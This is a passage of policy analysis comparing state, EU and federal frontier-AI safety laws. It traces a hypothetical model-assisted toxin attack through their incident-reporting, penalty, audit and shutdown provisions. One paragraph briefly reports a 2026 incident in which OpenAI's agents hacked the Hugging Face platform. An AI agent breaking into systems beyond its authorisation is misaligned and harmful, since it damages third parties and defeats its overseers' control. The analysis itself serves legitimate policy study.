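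The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would examine incident response mainly as the company's own framework describes it. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
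|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours from learning facts that support such a belief |
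| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
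| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| First summary of incidents for the legislature | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

### An attack, from the first day

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a man with no training in biology releases a toxin in a Chicago office building, after months of using a frontier model to correct his mistakes. Four people die and 56 are seriously injured, more than the 50 casualties the definition requires. Suppose also that everyone agrees the model's help was expert-level.

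The developer has no duty to report on that first day, because every deadline depends on what the company knows. Doctors may need days to recognize the poison, and the police may need weeks to find the man. Say they arrest him on 22 February and show the company the conversations from his laptop on 24 February. The company then has facts that support a reasonable belief, so its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 27 February. Its report to California is due by 11 March, 38 days after the attack.

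The company might have known sooner if its own monitoring had flagged the man's account in January. Once the poisoning was in the news, a safety team that remembered the account would probably have enough for a reasonable belief, which would start the 72 hours. But none of the three acts requires a developer to search its records after an attack, so whether anyone looks depends on what the company promised in its framework about identifying incidents.

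New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, even if the harm occurs elsewhere, as in the Chicago attack. California's SB 53 doesn't require the harm to occur in the state either. The developer of a widely available model would therefore have to report to all three states wherever the victims were.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If staff had seen in January that the man was close to finishing his weapon, there would have been no critical safety incident yet, because nobody had been hurt. The company could have called the police, but these acts would not have required it to. The rule would matter after the attack if the man was still free and had more of the toxin.

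The report can be short. In all three states it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short, plain statement of what happened. California's and New York's reporting forms must also cover whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. The company does not have to hand over the conversations, explain how its safeguards failed or describe any repair. It may amend the report when it learns more, but is not required to.

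A company's lawyers might still hesitate to file that short form, because the company has to explain in it why the event qualifies, which comes close to conceding that its model materially contributed to mass casualties. The acts exempt the report from public records requests, but none of them makes it inadmissible in a lawsuit by victims or their families. A large developer that did not file would risk a penalty of up to $1 million and the embarrassment of a late disclosure. But the lawsuits could cost far more than the penalty, so a company with a plausible argument that the information was already public might decide not to file.

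### What the offices may do with a report

OES must review the reports from developers. It or the Attorney General may then send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois gives its emergency management agency and Attorney General much the same choice. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to its Attorney General. None of these acts requires the offices to alert the FBI or a health department.

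A confidential report could reach a legislator with a bill waiting through the power to send reports onward. The three states also require periodic summaries with the companies' names removed, but those come too late to keep a policy window open. California's office would probably not include the February 2027 attack in a summary until January 2028, and Illinois's first summary is due a year later.

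The acts do not authorize the offices to inspect a company, demand its records or question its staff about an incident. An Attorney General could seek evidence through ordinary lawsuits and investigations, and the police could obtain a warrant for the conversations. In New York, the people named in a company's disclosure statement are responsible for receiving officials' inquiries, but the act sets no deadline for a reply.

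Unlike the other two, New York's office may write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring more reports when it judges that more disclosure would help safety and transparency. The act mentions information gathered after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information and the delivery of frameworks to the office. After the Chicago attack, the office could propose a rule requiring developers to explain what went wrong and what they have changed, without waiting for the legislature. A rule could not easily cover a foiled plot, though, because the statute defines a critical safety incident, and the legislature would have to change that definition.

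### Plots that hurt nobody

If the police had stopped the man before the release, the company would not have had to file an incident report in any of the three states. An employee could still tell the government. Even if nobody has been hurt, California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

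California's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and Illinois also covers disclosures to its emergency management agency. Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly, and report quarterly to officers and directors. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so a New York employee would have to rely on general labor law.

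Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same mechanism as the companies, but the states need not review their reports. The same definition of an incident applies, so a researcher's discovery that a model would explain how to make a toxin would not count as one. The researcher's warning might still persuade an official to call the company.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

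A developer whose model helped the Chicago attacker would owe no penalty for the attack itself. The states can penalize a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or not complying with its own framework. Illinois can also penalize one for failing to have an audit. A company that met these requirements would have broken none of these rules, even if its framework was mediocre.

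The penalties are small for the companies they apply to. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Operating without a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the costs. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties, so a small company that concealed an incident would not be fined under these acts.

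Illinois's penalty section also excludes lost equity value from property damage, which the act's definitions do not do. California and New York exclude it too.

New York and Illinois cannot have penalized anyone yet, because the duties in their laws begin on 1 January 2027. California's Attorney General has been able to sue since SB 53 took effect. A lawsuit would be public, but the incident reports that might lead to one are not. The first official account of them, an anonymized and aggregated report from OES, is due from January 2027. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether a low number means few incidents happened or the definition excludes most of them.

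### Whether a state could halt a model

None of the three acts authorizes a state office to order a developer to withdraw, restrict or change a model. After the Chicago attack, OES could read the company's report and forward it while the model went on answering questions. The company would probably restrict the model voluntarily within hours, if only because the public and its customers would expect it.

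The registration rule comes closest to a license, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. However, neither act lets officials refuse or revoke a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without one is the daily fine. A company's own framework might also commit it to withdrawing a model when certain evidence appears. Breaking that promise would violate the act, and the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty, but the acts do not provide for a court order enforcing the promise.

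An Attorney General might seek such an order under older laws. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, and California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges prohibit unlawful business practices. New York's Executive Law gives its Attorney General a similar power against repeated or persistent illegality. A judge might accept that a developer in breach of its framework should stop offering the model until it complies. But SB 53's remedy for that breach is a civil penalty, and the company would argue that the legislature chose it deliberately. This route also requires a violation, so it would be useless against a company that had kept all its commitments and still released a dangerous model.

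### Accepting a federal standard

SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reporting. OES may designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting section as long as it does so, and violates California's law if it does not.

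A guidance document can serve as the federal standard, so a federal agency could supply one without an act of Congress. The standard need not require reports to California. If OES accepted one under which developers reported only to the federal government, the state could learn of an attack on its residents later than a federal agency did, or not at all. New York's office may designate a federal standard on similar terms, but developers must send that office copies of their federal reports when they file them.

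Illinois's arrangement covers more but is harder to qualify for. A developer that follows a designated federal standard complies with the whole act, including the audit duty. However, the standard qualifies only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. If Congress responded to a biological incident with a law that required reports but not audits, California and New York could accept it as a substitute for their own reporting rules, while Illinois could not. These provisions all let the state decide whether a federal standard qualifies, whereas federal preemption would displace state law whether or not the state agreed.

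### Who checks the companies

In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors. The state Senate passed SB 813 by 37 to 0 in its final vote on 30 August, and Newsom approved it on 9 September, according to *SB 813* (2026) from the legislative tracker GovBuddy. The same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

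SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for recognition and the procedures for suspending or terminating it. The criteria must cover at least technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The act sets no deadline for the agency to recognize any organization.

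It also does not require any developer to hire such an organization. The office of the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework in a press release. Illinois will require audits but will have no state list of approved auditors. An organization recognized by California would have good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois demands, so the two laws may support each other.

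After an attack, SB 813 would matter mainly in court. If the Chicago victims sued the developer, an earlier audit under a standard the agency had identified would be relevant but not conclusive. The developer could present it as evidence of care, and the plaintiffs could argue that the auditor had missed the danger. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make the developer liable. In February 2027 there might be no such audit, because the agency would still have almost a year to finish its rules.

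Independent checking after an incident is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the bill, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated using about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An independent investigation of the Chicago attack might depend on the developer in the same way, since the developer would hold the conversations and control access to the model. SB 813 lets a recognized organization accept payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result, but the bill provides no public money for such work.

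When Newsom signed the two bills, he said the technology's possible consequences "demand sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The unanimous final vote on SB 813 is weak evidence that legislators would support a stricter bill, since SB 813 imposed no duty on developers.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

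The European Union has the power that the American states lack. Its AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the company is based, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

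The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and has no casualty threshold. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they largely set the criteria themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act by other means.

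If the same attack had happened in Lyon, a signatory would have had to send the AI Office a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in even one death. As in the American states, it would probably not have had to report a foiled plot in which the man used an ordinary account, because the act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred.

The larger difference is what officials can do next. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is 15 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

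To use this power, the Commission would have to gather evidence and hear the company, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so if an attacker used an older model, its provider's duties might not yet have begun.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, and its government's AI Security Institute tests them only by agreement with the companies that make them.

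## State provisions that were cut, vetoed or left pending

Two American states nearly gained a power like the European Commission's to take a dangerous model off the market. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and let the state's Attorney General ask a court to enforce the ban. Each state's legislature passed its bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to drop the ban.

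If a biological incident made legislators want stricter rules, they could reintroduce these texts within days. Committees have held hearings on them and lawyers have argued over their definitions, so they easily pass the test of readiness. But their opponents are also prepared and have already defeated each text once. How much an incident would improve a text's chances depends largely on whether the incident undercuts the argument that defeated it.

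| | SB 1047 as passed in August 2024 | SB 53 before the cuts of September 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Prohibited | No ban | Prohibited |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Casualties in the CBRN clause | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries |
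| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | For a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $10 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write down the conditions for a shutdown.

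The shutdown rule would have been less useful after an attack than its name suggests. If the attacker had used the company's own service, the company would probably have restricted it anyway. If he had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer, the developer could not have stopped that copy, and the bill did not require it to. The rule's main value was ensuring that a company could act quickly if it had to.

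The liability provisions would have mattered more. Only the Attorney General could have sued for a violation, but he could have sought damages, punitive damages, a penalty and a court order. For a model that cost $500 million in computing, the penalty for a first violation that caused a death could have reached $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability to customers. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have compared its safety protocol with those of other companies building similarly powerful models, so good precautions would have given it a defense even after a terrible attack.

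SB 1047 also gave developers less room than SB 53 does to argue that the information was already public. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, while SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A method scattered across specialist journals might meet SB 53's test but not SB 1047's.

Wiener made concessions before the bill reached Newsom. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed a June version that would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by a new state division, and a court could have ordered them to delete a model. The final bill required "reasonable care", replaced the certificate with an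 ordinary annual audit and dropped the division. It kept a Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in CBRN weapons.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to that lobbying and to pressure from national Democratic leaders, but this account comes from the losing side, since the center's sister organization had sponsored the bill.

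In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

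An attack would supply the evidence Newsom asked for if investigators found that a large general-purpose model had given the decisive help. An attack using a small model trained on biological data would confirm his warning about smaller models, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. No incident would answer his complaint that the bill regulated basic functions, but a sponsor could do so by limiting the duties to dangerous capabilities. Newsom's views will matter less after his term ends on 4 January 2027, because his successor will have no veto to defend.

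### What California took out of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its June 2025 report. The new bill was milder than the vetoed one from the start. In an analysis for a 16 July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "light-touch approach" and proposed several additions, including the annual audits, which would start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

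The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. By early September, according to an Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), the legislature had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer and instead told the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

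Some of the smaller edits would also matter after a biological incident. The July text counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so several poisonings by one group could have been added together to reach the required total of more than 100. It also made the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. Restoring that text would still not require a report on a plotter who used an ordinary account and was caught in time. To cover that case, a California sponsor would do better to copy SB 1047, which made the critical failure of a model's technical controls reportable when it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

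The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless it was amended further. They argued in a letter that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalize them. This position would be hard to defend in public after an attack in which a developer had withheld its records for weeks, but an attack that a company reported promptly would not weaken it.

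In the same letter, the trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build powerful and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The working group's report had made the same point. If an attacker used a model from a company with little revenue, legislators could extend SB 53's main duties to such companies and quote the industry's letter in support. The groups might reply that they had wanted a narrower law based on each model's risk, but they could hardly deny that the threshold leaves out some risky models.

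The case against audits has weakened even without an incident. In 2025 the committee worried that there were too few auditors. Since then, Illinois has required annual audits starting in 2028, and California's SB 813 has set up a way to recognize qualified organizations. A California legislator could now propose the Illinois rule, which the largest developers will have to follow anyway. Audits therefore seem the easiest to restore of all the provisions California cut, but they would be a weak response to an attack, since an auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan.

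### How New York gave up its release ban

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It did not mention the developer's judgment, so the Attorney General could have argued that a company had misjudged the risk and asked a court to stop the deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), an account by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the provision as less strict than it was, a ban only on models that the developer itself judged too risky.

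The definition of "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others, so the ban could plausibly have applied to a model already on the market. The ban also depended on the risk of critical harm, whether or not that harm had happened. The Chicago attack imagined earlier had too few victims to count as critical harm, but it could still have been evidence that the model might help someone hurt 100 people.

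Earlier amendments had also removed the bill's audits and whistleblower protections. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes, said his office believed that New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

The release ban was removed through a procedure particular to New York. The governor can offer to sign a bill in return for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature then enacts as a separate bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that crossed out the whole act and replaced it with text almost identical to California's SB 53. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened a veto if they refused. They had about ten days to negotiate.

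Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what they won back: the 72-hour deadline, the duty to report on a reasonable belief, more detailed safety plans and a new state office. They lost the release ban and a rule that would have applied to companies based on their computing spending instead of their revenue. That rule would have covered well-funded developers with few sales and Chinese companies with low revenue. Bores called the result proof that SB 53 was only a first step.

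Hochul wrote in her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A coalition including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress had asked legislators to reconsider the bill in a letter that the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces. Alphabet and Meta focused their lobbying in the state on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). David Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that the bill's supporters had held one too. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California on the day she signed the bill.

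The most developed objection came from the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open source AI developers. It argued that a company cannot foresee or prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download, because other people control how it is used. It predicted that the act would in effect ban the release of large open models in New York.

Whether an incident answers this objection depends on how the attacker got the model. If he used a company's own service, the objection hardly applies, because the company could have monitored his conversations and closed his account. If he downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards, the attack would make the disagreement more important without settling it. The alliance could say that no developer could have stopped him, and supporters of the ban could answer that this is why releasing the model was an unreasonable risk.

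Hochul's objection that "unreasonable risk" is not specific enough would still apply after any biological incident. But a sponsor could now propose something narrower than the 2025 bill, because the amended act already requires large developers to write down the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and what they will do about it. A short amendment could prohibit developers from releasing a model that crosses their own threshold for biological weapons unless the promised safeguards are in place, and let the Attorney General seek a court order. Companies might respond by setting vaguer thresholds, so the amendment would probably also need a minimum standard.

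### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced Utah's HB 286 for the 2026 session. Like SB 53, it put its heaviest duties on frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued them. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) summarizes these duties.

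The CBRN clause in the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286* was broader than California's. The harm threshold was the same, but the Utah clause covered a model's "assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon without requiring that assistance to be expert-level. A developer could not have avoided the clause by showing that its chatbot had given only elementary advice.

A House committee approved Utah HB 286 unanimously in late January 2026. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda without naming a single clause. The full House never voted on the bill, and the session ended on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the Senate, but Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*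 (2026), which tracked the bill, lists it as filed in the House that day.

Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah children's advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill. There is a little doubt about this, because KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, more than a week before the memo. In Florida that March, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and the state Senate had passed, saying that he shared the White House's position on state AI laws.

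In March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many factors affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

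He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), which covered a panel on 1 December. Utah legislators are also considering mandatory audits. Fiefia said they were weighing how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and how to do it without expanding government.

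A biological attack might help HB 286 less than its CBRN clause suggests. In its memo, the White House apparently objected to Utah regulating AI at all, and it gave no reason that an attack could refute. Fiefia himself told the panel that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A biological attack is the clearest example of such a risk, so by his reasoning the response would fall to Congress. The best argument for HB 286 in Utah is child protection, so an incident involving a teenager and a chatbot would probably help the bill more than a biological attack would.

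### Which states could act first in 2027

The main obstacles to these bills were two governors and the White House, not votes in the legislature. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the RAISE Act's sponsors in the New York Senate included Republicans. After an incident, a governor's early statements would therefore predict a bill's chances better than the number of its sponsors.

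| State | Legislature meets in 2027 | What can slow a bill | Control of the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | From 4 January to September | A bill waits 30 days for its first hearing unless three-quarters of the chamber waive the rule | Democratic |
| New York | From 6 January to about early June | A bill must be on members' desks for three days unless the governor asks for an immediate vote | Democratic |
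| Illinois | From 13 January to the end of May | Each chamber must read a bill on three separate days | Democratic |
| Utah | From 19 January to 5 March | The session lasts only 45 days | Republican |

New York could probably act fastest on biological weapons if its governor wanted to. The governor could request an immediate vote, which would let both chambers pass a bill in a day. Both have already approved the release ban, which is one sentence long.

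California legislators often get around the state's 30-day wait for new bills by replacing the text of a bill that has already completed it. The new law would take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber passed it as an urgency measure. Otherwise it would normally take effect the following January. Illinois already requires audits, so it would have less to add.

Utah has the earliest deadline, because its short session forces a decision by 5 March on HB 286, which the sponsor has already promised to bring back. If an incident happened after that date, Utah would need a special session or have to wait until 2028. Congress could also preempt all four states. Section 9(b) of the federal FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would block most of HB 286 and the audits that a California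 sponsor might try to restore.

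## Federal bills on frontier models

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The most complete bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop offering a dangerous model, a power that no state has given its officials. As introduced, the bill would also displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Its two lead sponsors have not agreed on whether it still should.

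### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much larger text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. This 269-page discussion draft, released on 4 June 2026, also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its rules on frontier models applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold the states use. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers, would have received $300 million over three years to oversee them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audits, the disclosure rules and the freeze on state laws would all have expired after three years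 unless Congress renewed them.

The freeze drew most of the criticism. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, objected to the draft. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI also objected, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

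The draft was split into several bills because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. The bills sent to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

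The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. The Act also assigns oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of the center. The sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and its three-year expiry date, and narrowed the preemption clause from state laws on model development to state laws on three listed subjects.

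### What each size of company must do

The text Obernolte filed in the U.S. House of Representatives measures a company's size, including its affiliates, over the previous 36 months. A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, and the duties of the lower tiers still apply to it.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
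| Frontier | Any | Any | A transparency report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly audit of compliance with it, registration, and a summary every three months of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

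These tests cover some well-funded developers whose sales fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would still not need a safety framework. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if an attacker used a model from a company just below a threshold, only Congress could extend the larger companies' duties to that company.

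The penalties would be heavier than those in the state laws. A violation could cost a developer $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a new violation. Frontier developers of any size would be liable, whereas the state laws fine only large ones. The U.S. Attorney General could also ask a court to order a company to comply, which none of the three state acts provides for. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and bring the same suits, though a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

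The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. In principle, these would replace the standards that the state laws let each company set for itself. But the bill only requires the rules to address each subject on its list, so an administration that disliked regulation could write weak ones. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, which avoids the wait for Senate confirmation but makes the office only as active as the Secretary wants.

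### What the outside verifiers judge

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois's auditors by judging whether a company's plan and precautions were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is one life a year, and a model that speeds up medical research could plausibly save many more. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives a year, and the benefits may no longer outweigh the risk. There have been too few attacks of this kind to show which estimate is closer. Much would therefore depend on the verifier's judgment and on the methods the Under Secretary approved when licensing the verifier.

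The verifier must report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill penalizes a company that withholds records or skips these steps, but it does not expressly require the company to make the corrections.

The bill relies partly on verifiers' interest in being strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the company failed to act. Victims of an attack, however, could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so it would not be liable to them for a merely careless assessment.

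After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff, so officials could learn why the safeguards had failed. The state offices have no equivalent power.

The frameworks and verification would not be ready soon if Congress passed the bill in response to an attack. If the president signed it on 1 April 2027, the rules for frameworks and verifiers would be due by 28 September. Companies would not need frameworks until April 2028, and verification would probably start late in 2028, a year after the first verifier got its license.

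### How fast the Secretary could stop a model

The emergency power in section 8 has no such delay. It allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Once the bill became law, the Secretary could use this power as soon as they had appointed the Under Secretary, whom they must consult but may overrule.

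The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can explain why in writing and serve the order immediately. The order takes effect when the company receives it.

Suppose the act had been in force during the Chicago attack imagined earlier, in which police showed the developer the attacker's conversations on 24 February. If police had told the Commerce Department as well, the Secretary could have served a provisional order the same day, three days before the company's incident report was due. The order would have lasted 45 days, until 10 April. The company could have requested a hearing as late as 6 March, and the Secretary would then have had 30 days to decide, until 5 April. That could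 have left only five days to issue a final order, which is valid only if a provisional order is still in effect. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them with a new written finding each time.

During the provisional order, the company could go to court only to argue that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. After a final order, the federal district court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

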